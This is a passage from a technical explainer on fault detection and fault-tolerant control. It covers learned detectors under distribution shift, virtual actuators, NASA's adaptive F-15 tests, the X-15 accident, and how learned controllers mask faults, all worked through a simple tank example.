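The system detected 87 per cent of faulty samples in the supplied data, with no false alarms. The team had used 16 of the 23 faulty recordings to tune the detector, but it did just as well on the other seven, with an average detection rate of 90 per cent. The filter delayed some alarms, and the system took about 24 minutes to detect the 4 mm leak.

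The absence of false alarms was weaker evidence than it looked, because it was based on 46 minutes of healthy data, taken from the first two minutes of each of the 23 faulty recordings, and the engine followed the same speed pattern every time. The two completely healthy recordings were used to train the autoencoder.

The secret test used city driving and had no leaks. The system now detected 100 per cent of faulty samples, but the false-alarm rate averaged 52.6 per cent, and on healthy driving it was 91.3 per cent. Because the filter never turns an alarm off, the alarm typically began in the first tenth of a healthy drive. The perfect detection rate is therefore not much of an achievement, because if a false alarm starts before the fault does, every faulty sample counts as a correct detection.

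The entry still won, with a score of 71.2 per cent against 60.5 for the runner-up. The score is the average of the detection rate, the identification accuracy and 100 per cent minus the false-alarm rate. A system that sounded the alarm all the time would be useless to operators, but it would have scored 55 per cent if it identified faults as accurately as the winner.

This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a learned component's training data and the data it receives in operation. The autoencoder was trained on healthy signals from one driving cycle. City driving produced combinations of signals that were not in the training data, so the autoencoder reconstructed them poorly, and the program treated the reconstruction error as a fault. The tank's T-squared alarm at a harmless level that was not in its training data has the same cause.

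The part of the system that identifies faults performed better. It gave the true fault an average probability of 66.2 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent for the same three fault types in the supplied data. Its structure may have helped, because it came from the engine's equations, which hold in any driving cycle. But Coursey and colleagues did not test a version without that structure, so its contribution is unknown.

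The simplest remedy is to train the autoencoder further on healthy city driving, but this works only until the vehicle meets another unfamiliar road, load or season. Coursey and colleagues therefore suggest continual learning, in which the detector keeps training during operation on data that appear healthy. A slowly growing fault can also appear healthy at first, so the detector could learn it as normal.

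Jung and colleagues suggest starting with a network trained on a similar machine, generating artificial variations of the existing data, or making more use of the physical model. Artificial data can help with a known kind of variation. For example, an engineer can multiply a healthy sensor signal by 1.1 to imitate a reading 10 per cent too high, but the altered data doesn't include the controller's reaction to the false reading.

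### Detectors that can withhold judgement

A detector could also recognise unfamiliar conditions and give no verdict on them. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) train several copies of each residual network from different random starting values. Each copy predicts both the next reading and the variance of the noise around it. The average of the predicted variances measures the noise in the process. The variance of the predicted readings across copies measures how much the copies differ, which tends to be more where they had little training data.

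Suppose three copies of the model predict tank readings of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 cm, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Because the predictions are close together, the program compares the actual reading with their average, 2.0 cm. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the alarm limit is 2.58 times the square root of the noise variance plus the variance between the predictions, or about 1.3 cm. A reading of 4 cm therefore triggers an alarm. If the level is far outside the training range and the copies predict 12, 15 and 18 cm, the program does not use the residual and instead reports that the level is out of range.

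In consistency-based diagnosis, false alarms do more harm than missed alarms, because only a false alarm can rule out the true fault. Mohammadi and colleagues compared their method with the same networks using a fixed alarm limit. They tested both on a simulated pair of water tanks, the exhaust-cleaning system of a heavy truck and the LiU-ICE engine.

| System | False alarms, fixed limit | False alarms, new method | Missed faults, fixed limit | Missed faults, new method |
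|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 50.9% |
| Engine | 2.5% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

The method reduced false alarms by at least 70 per cent in all three systems but missed more faults, especially in the truck. Nearly all of the reduction came from the variable alarm limit. On the engine, that limit alone reduced false alarms to 0.5 per cent, with 35.9 per cent of faults missed. Also ignoring unfamiliar data raised missed faults to 38.4 per cent without changing the rounded false-alarm rate, but it made individual residuals less likely to respond to the wrong fault, which helps with isolation.

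Faults go undetected because a new fault and a new but healthy way of running the plant can both push the data outside the training range, and the program has no sure way to tell them apart. Disagreement between copies is also an imperfect warning, since all the copies may agree despite an unusual value in a signal that had little influence during training. A separate program that checks whether the inputs are unusual gave a lower overall diagnosis error on the two tanks and the truck, but not on the engine.

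The networks can also learn the wrong relation. In the two-tank simulation, one residual kept responding to a blocked pipe that should not have affected it, because its network had learned a correlation that the blockage disturbed. As a remedy, Mohammadi and colleagues suggest training each network on recordings of faults elsewhere in the plant, which makes good use of scarce fault data. A recording of a leaking tank, for example, shows healthy behaviour under unusual conditions if the network models only the relation between the valve command and the inflow.

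A detector that withholds judgement in unfamiliar conditions can miss faults, which the false-alarm rate does not measure. On a long drive in such conditions, it could stay silent nearly all the time and still have an excellent false-alarm rate. The operator, or the program that responds to faults, therefore needs a separate signal that the detector is out of range, and another layer has to protect the plant in the meantime.

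## Responding to a detected fault

A diagnosis is useful only if it leads to a suitable response. The choices run from carrying on as before to stopping the plant.

| Response | Example on the tank | What the decision requires |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and schedule a repair | A spare level sensor reads 3 cm low | Confidence that the fault will stay harmless until the repair |
| Reduce the load | Lower the desired level by 10 cm, so that a sensor reading 25 cm low would bring the real level to 10 cm instead of the 20 cm limit | A safer way of running the plant |
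| Correct the faulty signal | Add 5 cm to a sensor that reads 5 cm low | The location and size of the fault |
| Reconfigure the controller | Use a drain valve to control the level after the inlet valve jams | The location and usually the size, plus another way to act on the process |
| Move to a safe state | Close the separate shut-off valve | Only that the level has passed a limit |

Blanke and colleagues write that many faults require stopping the process to avoid damage or injury. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its control system has to keep flying it with the parts that still work.

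### The time available

A response helps only if it takes effect before the process reaches its limit:

detection time + isolation time + reconfiguration time < time to the limit

Suppose the tank's inlet valve jams 5 points too far open while the level is at its desired value. The inflow is then too high by 2.5 cm of level per second, and after t seconds the level is 25 (1 − 0.9^t) cm too high. The level reaches the float switch at 15 cm after 9 seconds and would reach the 20 cm limit after 16. A response meant to keep the tank running has only 9 seconds to work, because the float switch then trips and closes the inlet.

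Suppose also that the tank has two level sensors, a flow meter and a drain valve. The flow meter shows the excess inflow within a second. If the meter were wrong, the residuals of the two observers that use it would move clearly away from zero within another two seconds. If they don't, the inlet valve is at fault. The drain valve then needs three seconds to open, so the whole response takes six seconds. By then the level is 11.7 cm too high, and the drain can start to bring it down.

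| Inlet valve jams open by | Reaches the float switch (15 cm) | Reaches the limit (20 cm) | Is a 6-second response fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 14 s | Only approaches it | Yes |
| 5 points | 9 s | 16 s | Yes |
| 10 points | 4 s | 5 s | No |
| 20 points | 2 s | 3 s | No |

For the two larger jams, only the trip can be fast enough, and it must close the shut-off valve within about a second.

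The time available to respond also determines how much evidence the detector can collect before raising an alarm. A slowly creeping valve takes hours to bring the tank to its limit, so the detector can wait for strong evidence. A detector for jammed valves has to decide within a second or two, so it will give more false alarms unless the fault is large enough to stand out from the noise.

### Passive and active fault-tolerant control

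Fault-tolerant control keeps a process running acceptably despite a fault. In the passive form, a single fixed controller handles a range of faults and needs no diagnosis. The tank's rule u = −0.8 y does this to some extent. If the valve is half blocked, the loop stays stable and only responds more slowly. Doubling the gain to 1.6 would restore the original speed. But using that gain all the time would make a healthy valve move twice as far in response to sensor noise, and no gain helps if the valve has jammed.

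Active fault-tolerant control changes the controller after a fault has been diagnosed. On the tank, it would raise the gain to 1.6 only after the program had found the blockage. Blanke and colleagues call this fault accommodation, because the controller keeps its sensors and actuators and only its parameters change. Accommodation is possible as long as the plant's state can still be determined from the measurements and controlled with the actuators. If the fault breaks the loop, as a jammed valve does, the engineer has to reconfigure it with other sensors or actuators.

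A passive design works immediately and can't respond to the wrong fault, but it gives up some performance while the plant is healthy. An active design can perform better before and after the fault if the diagnosis is correct and arrives in time. The two designs also work together, since a robust controller can keep the plant safe while the program diagnoses the fault.

### Correcting blocks around an unchanged controller

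Engineers can keep the existing controller and place a correcting block between it and the faulty plant. The block is a virtual sensor if a sensor has failed and a virtual actuator if an actuator has.

A virtual sensor replaces the missing reading with an estimate from an observer. *Fault Tolerant Control of Power Systems in presence of Sensor Failure* (2015) gives the formula

ỹ = P y + (C − P C_f) x̂

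where y contains the actual readings and x̂ is the estimated state. The matrices C and C_f describe how the healthy and the faulty set of sensors respond to the state, and P keeps the good readings and removes the bad ones. If the first of the tank's two level sensors dies, the formula replaces its reading with the observer's estimate and passes on the second sensor's reading unchanged.

The program must still be able to determine the state from the remaining sensors. If both level sensors failed, it could estimate the level from the flow meter and the model, but no measurement would correct the estimate. If a customer then drew an unmeasured 0.5 cm a second, the real level would settle 5 cm too low while the estimated deviation stayed at zero.

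A virtual actuator translates the controller's commands for the actuators that still work. Suppose that each point of opening of the tank's drain valve removes 0.25 cm a second. The controller commands an inlet change of u, which a healthy inlet valve would turn into 0.5 u. The jammed valve supplies a constant 2.5 instead. The block therefore needs a drain opening v with

2.5 − 0.25 v = 0.5 u, so v = 10 − 2 u

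If the controller tries to close the inlet by 3 points, the block opens the drain by 16. The drain removes 4 cm a second and the jammed inlet adds 2.5, so the net effect is −1.5 cm a second, the same as with a healthy valve. The readings then match those from a healthy tank. Researchers call this fault hiding.

Often the replacement can't reproduce the lost actuator's effect immediately. The block then also simulates the difference between the healthy plant and the real one. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018), which applies the method to a small power source on the electricity grid, uses the equations

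command to the plant = M x_Δ + N u

reading for the controller = actual reading + C x_Δ

Here x_Δ is the simulated difference, and the engineer chooses the matrices M and N. For the tank, apart from the constant 10, N is −2 and x_Δ stays at zero.

The remaining actuators can fully replace the lost one if

rank(B_f) = rank([B B_f])

The columns of B are the directions in which the actuators push the state before the fault, and the columns of B_f are the directions for the actuators that still work after it. The condition means that the working actuators can together push the state in every direction that the full set could. The tank's only state is its level, so the drain meets the condition. If the inlet brought in hot liquid and the controller also had to hold the temperature, the drain would not be enough, because draining a well-mixed tank changes its level but not its temperature.

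The rank condition does not account for the actuators' limits. The drain can remove liquid but not add any, so it cannot help if the inlet jams 5 points too far closed and the level is falling.

When an exact replacement is impossible, the engineer can aim to keep the loop stable and hold the most important outputs at their desired values. The engineer has to check stability separately, and Richter and Lunze design the block both to hide the fault and to keep the loop stable. *Control reconfiguration of a thermofluid process by means of a virtual actuator* (Richter, Schlage and Lunze, 2007) applies the method to a process with flowing, heated liquid.

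The engineer designs the block by comparing the healthy plant with the reconfigured one, without needing to know the controller. *FTC with Dynamic Virtual Actuators* adds that the block is inactive while the plant is healthy. In principle, this makes the method attractive for a neural network, which an engineer can't easily redesign by hand. But the block reproduces the healthy plant only as well as its model allows, and a network may respond badly to small differences that a simple linear controller would tolerate.

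### When the response does harm

These guarantees depend on the diagnosis. *Fault-tolerant control under controller-driven sampling using virtual actuator strategy* (2013) describes a bank of virtual actuators and a mechanism that switches to the one for the diagnosed fault. Its proof that the process still reaches the desired value assumes the diagnosis is correct.

A wrong diagnosis can make a small problem worse. Suppose the tank leaks 0.5 cm a second, which leaves the level 1 cm too low. If the program misdiagnoses the leak as a sensor reading 5 cm low, it adds 5 cm to every reading. The controller then closes the valve further, and the real level settles 5 cm too low while the corrected reading is zero. The observer's residual also settles at zero, so checking it afterwards would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

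Starting even a correct response can upset the process. If the sensor really reads 5 cm low, the reading before the correction is −1 and the valve is 0.8 points further open than normal. The correction raises the reading to 4, and the controller closes the valve by 4 points within a second. In a long pipe, such a sudden movement can cause a pressure surge. The program can instead phase in the correction over ten seconds, but the level then stays too high for longer.

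Many controllers add up past errors to remove a lasting offset, and the sum built up during a fault can push the process the wrong way after the switch. Engineers therefore reset this sum so that the command doesn't jump. They also keep each setting for a minimum time, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a loop unstable even if it is stable with either one alone. The same precautions apply to switching from a learned controller to a fallback.

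### NASA's F-15 flight tests

An adaptive controller can respond to a fault without diagnosing it, by adjusting itself until the errors shrink. In 2006 NASA began flight tests of a neural-network version on a heavily modified F-15 fighter.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a design in which a conventional controller moved the control surfaces so that the aircraft would follow a model of good handling. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to its commands. Each network was essentially a weighted sum of signals such as commands and tracking errors.

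The networks adjusted their weights up to 80 times a second, but only while an error was outside a dead zone, so that they would not learn from small errors. The engineers set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres. They also limited the size of the weights and put safety monitors in the flight-critical computer. According to Bosworth, these safeguards disengaged the system only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

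Software simulated a failure by freezing the left stabilator either at its position for steady flight or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The two stabilators are movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With one frozen, a pitch command produced half the usual pitching effect and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Both gave the healthy aircraft a 2 for precise tracking. With the frozen stabilator, the ratings were:

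| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-flight position | A | 5, and 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Steady-flight position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's first two ratings show how much a person can adapt. With practice, both pilots learned to fly the aircraft despite the failure, so the networks had less to improve.

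Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of phase and sustain each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem mainly to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch network. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected the problem, but the roll errors stayed inside that weight's dead zone even during the oscillation, so the network did not adapt.

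*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) found a deeper cause. One of the network inputs was calculated from the same error that drove the learning, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. Together with a delay of about 0.05 seconds, this led to increasingly strong corrections and then to oscillation. A proof guaranteed that the errors and weights would stay bounded, but a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft hard to fly.

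Their new version removed that input, used one smaller dead zone for each axis and slowed the learning during aggressive manoeuvres. With the stabilator frozen at its steady-flight position, the average rating for precise tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old networks and 3 with the new ones. In a series of banked turns, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees a second without adaptation to 7 with the new networks. The ratings are weak evidence, since an average of 5 could come from one 3 and one 7, and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive conclusion would need more ratings.

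The old networks had done better with another type of fault. They significantly improved pitch control when software made the aircraft less stable by changing the movement of the small wings ahead of the main wing.

### Adapting one layer of a network

Newer controllers use much larger networks, and changing every weight during operation takes a lot of computation and can erase what the network has learned. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, therefore change only one layer. They first train a network on simulated faults to add corrections to a conventional controller. Then they simulate faults not in the training data, add small random changes to one layer at a time and measure the average effect on the tracking error. The layer whose changes reduce the error most adapts in operation.

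The test used a simulated spacecraft with four reaction wheels. One wheel lost 50 per cent of its effectiveness for 15 seconds and another lost 75 per cent for 30 seconds. Adapting the fourth of the network's six layers, which the analysis had selected, gave a smaller error than adapting the first layer, the fifth layer or none. But the published comparison covers only one fault scenario and omits the two obvious alternatives, adapting the last layer and adapting the whole network.

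The paper proves that the error shrinks exponentially to within a fixed bound. The proof assumes that every wheel keeps some of its effect, so it doesn't cover a wheel that stops completely.

Taheri and colleagues also added a diagnosis module that estimated how much effectiveness each wheel had lost. For the wheel with a 50 per cent loss, the module estimated 40 per cent, and tracking improved. For the wheel with a 75 per cent loss, it estimated only 45 per cent, and tracking was worse than without the module. Both estimates were accurate enough to meet the paper's condition for a smaller error bound, but a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

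### An added corrective controller for simulated robots

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero et al., 2026) leaves the learned policy unchanged and adds a second controller beside it. This controller compares the robot's joint movements with a recording of healthy movement and learns small corrections. It gains influence only after a sustained drop in the robot's performance. Its corrections have a fixed maximum size and are not allowed to oppose the policy's overall action.

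The tests used three simulated walking or running robots with weakened actuators, stiffer joints or higher ground friction. The table shows the average reward over 30 runs at moderate fault levels, where higher is better. The "Trained on faults" policy was exposed to random faults during training. The "Estimates the fault" policy also receives a running estimate of the fault's type and severity.

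| Robot and fault | Policy alone | Trained on faults | Estimates the fault | Corrective controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, actuators | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
| HalfCheetah, joints | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
| Ant, actuators | 4,542 | 5,278 | 3,128 | 5,622 |
| Ant, joints | 3,816 | 4,001 | 3,376 | 4,728 |
| Ant, friction | 3,796 | 3,528 | 2,207 | 4,551 |
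| Humanoid, actuators | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 | 13,981 |
| Humanoid, joints | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid, friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 9,265 | 19,825 |

The corrective controller beat the unchanged policy in all nine cases, although the results varied widely between runs. For the Humanoid with weak actuators, the average was 13,981 with a standard deviation of 5,624. Other methods of adding corrections, not shown here, narrowly beat the corrective controller on the Ant with stiff joints or high friction.

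At some of the most severe fault levels, the Ant and the Humanoid did worse with the corrective controller than without it. The tests limited the Humanoid's actuator and joint faults to its legs, because similar faults throughout the body made it collapse almost immediately with or without adaptation.

### Whether adaptation can replace diagnosis

Jayasinghe and colleagues present their controller as a way to recover from faults without identifying them. In simulation, their results support this for weakened actuators and for changes in the robot or its surroundings. The spacecraft study was also a simulation. The F-15 results come from real flights, but the fault was a control surface that software held still. Battle damage is a harder test because it can also change the airflow and weaken the structure.

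None of these experiments included a sensor fault. All three methods adapt to reduce a measured error, so they would learn the wrong correction from a false measurement. Suppose the tank's controller learns an extra valve opening that brings the measured level to its desired value. With a leak of 0.5 cm a second, this corrects a level that was 1 cm too low. With a sensor that reads 5 cm low, the same learning raises the real level from 4 cm too high to 5 cm too high. If the sensor reads 25 cm low, the level rises toward 25 cm too high instead of 20, and only the trip prevents an overflow.

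A diagnosis module can tell these cases apart if the plant has enough instruments, but a poor estimate can be worse than no estimate. The fault-estimating policy scored best on two of the three HalfCheetah faults but did worse than the unchanged policy on every Ant and Humanoid fault, even though its training had covered the same types and severities of fault as the test. The two policies were also trained differently, so the estimates may not be the only reason.

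Diagnosis also shows how much control is left. After the larger stabilator failures on the F-15, the remaining surfaces kept the aircraft balanced but were closer to the ends of their travel. In gentle formation flying, the aircraft responded much as it did with the smallest failure, but a full-stick roll was more likely to push a surface to its limit. Good handling after adaptation does not reveal this risk, but a pilot who knows about the failure can avoid such a manoeuvre.

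## How a learned controller changes fault detection

Every feedback controller masks faults to some degree, whether or not it learns. The neural networks on the F-15, for example, could restore good handling while the remaining control surfaces moved closer to their limits, and a pilot could not feel the difference during gentle flying.

### Faults that feedback hides

The rule u = −0.8 y leaves a small error after a fault, because it holds the valve away from its normal opening only while the reading is off. Many industrial controllers remove this error with integral control, which adds up past errors and keeps moving the valve until the reading is back at the desired level. Once everything has settled, the example tank looks like this (levels and residuals in centimetres, valve in points from normal):

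| Fault | Controller | Reading | Real level | Valve | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 1 cm a second | u = −0.8 y | −2 | −2 | +1.6 | −2 |
| Leak of 1 cm a second | Integral | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Sensor reads 5 cm low | u = −0.8 y | −1 | 4 | +0.8 | −1 |
| Sensor reads 5 cm low | Integral | 0 | 5 | +1 | −1 |

Under integral control, the leak shows up only in the valve position and the residual. The sensor fault is worse, because the reading matches the setpoint while the real level is 5 cm too high.

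The residual is the same under both controllers because the observer receives the valve command and accounts for its effect. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states that feedback makes faults harder to detect by weakening their effects. Its detectors received both the controller's commands and the sensor readings, and they found all three faults introduced into a helicopter model under feedback control.

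Integral control abruptly stops masking the leak when the valve runs out of travel. If the tank's valve can open 10 points beyond normal, the controller can make up for leaks of up to 5 cm a second, and an operator who watches only the level will see nothing wrong as the leak grows to that size. With a leak of 6 cm a second, the level settles 10 cm too low.

A learned controller that remembers past readings can develop much the same behaviour without anyone designing it, because a reward that penalises lasting errors favours that behaviour.

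### Larger movements, larger model errors

This holds only if the observer's model is exact. In the earlier example, where the valve's real factor was 0.55 and the model's 0.5, the error in the estimate of a healthy tank follows

e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) + 0.05 u(k)

The residual can therefore be wrong by up to 0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.1 times the largest valve movement. When the reading is 6 cm too low, the conventional rule opens the valve by about 5 points, which produces an error of at most about 0.5 cm. That is tolerable. A policy trained to correct deviations quickly might open the valve by 20 points, and the error could then reach 2 cm, as large as the signal from a leak of 1 cm a second. The error takes about four seconds to build up, but even a one-second movement of 20 points produces an error of 1 cm.

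The model error can hide a leak or cause a false alarm, depending on which way the valve moves. If a customer with a metered pipe draws so much liquid that the valve has to stay 20 points further open than normal, the error adds 2 cm to the residual and cancels the signal from a leak of 1. If the customer draws so little that the valve stays 20 points further closed than normal, the error subtracts 2 cm, and a healthy tank appears to leak.

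An adaptive threshold prevents most of these false alarms but makes small leaks harder to detect. The limit rises from 2.5 to 4.5 cm while the valve is 20 points from normal. The smallest leak that can cross it without any contribution from noise is then 2.25 cm a second instead of 1.25.

Large valve movements can also make a fault easier to detect. With a half-blocked valve, the residual settles at half the valve's movement, while the limit grows by only a tenth of it. The residual therefore crosses the limit once the valve stays more than 6.25 points from normal. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) generalizes this comparison. A larger control input makes a fault easier to detect if the fault's effect grows faster with the input than the limit does, and harder if it grows more slowly.

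These figures assume that engineers know how wrong the model can be. A learned controller may use valve positions whose effect no one has measured. If engineers estimated the factor of 0.5 from records in which the valve stayed within 5 points of normal, they have little evidence about what happens at 20 points. A real valve might deliver only 0.4 at that position. The residual would then settle at −4, and noise would push it past even the widened limit of 4.5 within seconds. Engineers can avoid this by testing the plant over the whole range the policy may use, or by restricting the policy to the range they have tested.

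### A new normal after retraining

Retraining a controller changes the data that a healthy plant produces. Suppose random draws from the tank disturb its level, sensor noise is negligible, and a program raises an alarm when the valve moves more than three standard deviations from normal. With u = −0.8 y, the valve on a healthy tank exceeds this limit in 0.27 per cent of readings. If retraining doubles the gain to 1.6, the level becomes steadier, but the valve moves 1.7 times as much and exceeds the old limit in about 8 per cent of readings, even on a healthy tank.

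*A general representation form of system data* (Ding and Li, 2026) expresses this dependence mathematically for linear plants. It splits every record of commands and readings into the plant's intended behaviour and its response to whatever the model doesn't explain, including faults. The controller's settings affect both parts. A detector trained on such records, like the principal component model that learned the rule u = −0.8 y along with the physics of the tank, may therefore need new healthy data whenever the controller is retrained. If the controller adapts continuously, there is no settled period in which to collect them.

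An observer works better because it only compares the reading with what the command should produce, whatever the reason for the command. But this advantage disappears if the observer shares a process model with a controller that keeps learning. If the tank starts to leak 1 cm a second, the learning program will eventually add the same constant loss to the model. The controller then works well and the residual returns to zero, even though the tank is still leaking. The supervisor therefore needs a separate model that the controller cannot update. That model will not follow harmless changes either, such as gradual wear in the valve, so an engineer has to review it periodically.

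### Wrong actions with healthy hardware

A learned controller can also make a bad decision when every sensor and actuator works. Suppose an unfamiliar combination of readings leads the policy to hold the valve 4 points too far open. The level climbs towards the 20 cm limit exactly as the model predicts, so the residual stays at zero. The fault detector correctly reports no hardware fault, even though the level could soon pass the limit.

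Hardware faults and bad control can also occur together, as they did in the fatal X-15 accident of 15 November 1967. The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew at up to Mach 6.7 and 350,000 feet. The aircraft that crashed, X-15-3, had a "self-adaptive" controller, which used no machine learning in the modern sense but adjusted its gains in flight. No single fixed gain suits both thin and thick air, because control surfaces have little effect in thin air and a strong effect in thick air.

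NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical disturbance in an onboard experiment, which spread to the aircraft's systems. The disturbance made the control system less effective and added to the pilot's workload. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Barshi and Statler, 2015) reports that the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) reports that the adaptive controller then made the aircraft oscillate as it fell into thicker air. The pitching grew until aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft apart, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams.

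In the tank example, a gain that suits one condition can cause growing oscillations in another. A gain of 5 is acceptable when the valve is half-blocked, because each deviation is 0.35 times the size of the one before. If the valve clears and the gain stays at 5, each deviation is 1.6 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction. An observer with the correct valve factor would show no fault, because the tank responds normally to bad commands.

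Investigators have disagreed about the other causes. The original accident board found that the cockpit instruments had worked properly and that Adams had lost control through distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. Orr and colleagues instead describe failures of power, flight control and instruments that strongly influenced his decisions, and find design oversights in how the aircraft presented information to the pilot. NASA says only that the adaptive controller contributed to the accident. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances of the aircraft's abnormal behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the controller.

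The controller had worked on earlier flights. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only loss of crew in a flight accident involving a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That record is weak evidence about how safe such controllers are, because few crewed vehicles have used them.

### One residual for control and diagnosis

Control and fault detection look like separate tasks, but for linear systems they can use the same signal. Ding, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Application of the unified control and detection framework*, set out a theory that grew from attempts in the late 1980s to design a controller and a fault detector together. They show that any linear controller that stabilises a linear plant from its measured outputs can be written as

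u = F x̂ + Q r + v

Here x̂ is an observer's estimate of the state, r is the observer's residual, and v depends on the target value. F is a fixed gain, and Q is a stable linear filter whose output may depend on past residuals as well as the present one.

For the tank, the conversion takes one line. The reading equals the estimate plus the residual, so

u = −0.8 y = −0.8 x̂ − 0.8 r

Both F and Q are −0.8. An integral controller has a Q with memory, and Ding and Li point out that the result covers this case too. After a fault in the tank, integral control settles with u = −r, so the valve stays one point further open for every centimetre by which the residual is below zero. The earlier table shows this for both faults. Because the valve's position contains the same information as the settled residual, it cannot distinguish between faults that produce the same settled residual.

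One observer can serve both the controller and the fault detector, which saves computation. In *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) obtain a second residual from the same observer by comparing the actual command with the one the control law should produce. On the tank, the second residual would reveal that the control computer is running the wrong program, which the ordinary residual cannot do.

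The shared observer is also a shared weakness. If its model is wrong, the controller and the detector can both go wrong at once.

Part of this carries over to neural networks. An observer can run beside any policy, because it needs only the commands and the readings.

Engineers can also build the network into the framework from the start. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (2023) keeps a base controller with an observer and allows Q to be nonlinear. The learned part receives the difference between measured and predicted outputs and adds a correction to the base controller's command. A version for the tank would be

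u = −0.8 x̂ + q

where q is the network's correction. If the designer limits q to 3 points in either direction, the network can shift the level by at most 3 cm, however badly it was trained. This follows because the residual of an exact model does not depend on the valve, so the network never reacts to the effects of its own corrections. With an inexact model it does, and the engineer then also has to limit how strongly the network amplifies the residual.

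The linear result does not cover a network that maps readings straight to valve positions. Its training does not require it to compute a residual or an estimate of the level internally, so the detector needs a separate observer. Ding and Li extend their representation to nonlinear systems only under certain conditions, and an engineer would have to show that a particular plant and policy meet them.

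The second residual is also much less useful, because no simple law gives the correct command. Comparing the network with a duplicate would expose a computing error but not a bad decision, since the duplicate would make the same one. Comparing it with the rule u = −0.8 y would flag the network's improvements on the rule as well as its mistakes.

### Adding test signals

Some faults cannot be detected until the controller moves an actuator, and a good controller may hold a valve almost still for hours. In active diagnosis, the supervisor adds a small test signal to the controller's command and checks whether the plant responds as it should.

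Suppose the supervisor alternately opens and closes the tank's valve by a small amount every second, on top of the rule u = −0.8 y. It looks for the pattern that a half-blocked valve would produce in the residual, using a cumulative-sum test that gives one false alarm in 20 days. With the same residual noise as before (a standard deviation of 0.5 cm), the approximate results are:

| Test signal | Swing in the level of a healthy tank | Average time to detect a half-blocked valve |
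|---|---|---|
| 1 point either way | 0.3 cm | 207 s |
| 2 points either way | 0.7 cm | 52 s |
| 4 points either way | 1.3 cm | 13 s |

Halving the test signal halves the disturbance but quadruples the time to detection. Testing continuously would also move the valve 86,400 times a day and wear it out, so the supervisor might test once an hour or only when there are other signs of a fault.

*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) presents a method that computes test signals while a system is operating. In one simulation, a feedback-controlled system could match any of five models. Two of the parameters differed by only half a per cent from one model to the next. The user limited the energy of the test signal to keep the disturbance small, and the method identified the correct model after 400 time steps. Such a method chooses among the models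 it is given, so it cannot identify a fault that none of them describes.

The controller can also cancel the test signal. If the supervisor adds a steady extra opening of 1 point to the tank's command, the rule u = −0.8 y cancels four-fifths of it within seconds, and integral control cancels all of it. The test signal therefore has to change faster than the controller reacts. An engineer can calculate the required speed for a linear controller, but for a neural network it may vary with the situation, and the test may produce a pattern of readings that was not in the training data.

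Learned controllers sometimes make test movements of their own. Schoellig and colleagues describe dual control, in which the controller aims for good performance while also probing the plant for data that reduce its uncertainty. A fault detector could use the same movements, but the ones that most improve a process model may not be the best for distinguishing a blocked valve from a leak. If the supervisor runs its own test without signalling this to an exploring controller, the controller may also learn from the disturbed data.

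### Two research communities

The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues reviews a decade of learning-based control and lists more than 300 references. It covers stability, safety filters and several ways of estimating uncertainty, but it does not discuss broken sensors or actuators, or fault diagnosis. It comes closest when it groups model errors with outside disturbances in a single term, w, and proves that the plant stays near its target if w is bounded.

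For the tank under u = −0.8 y with a healthy sensor, such a guarantee would be

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5^k |x(0)| + 2 × (largest disturbance so far)

A leak of 1 cm a second counts as a disturbance of 1, so the level ends up no more than 2 cm from its target. The guarantee holds, but no one learns that the tank is leaking. This version of the guarantee does not cover a biased level sensor, because it assumes that the controller knows the real level.

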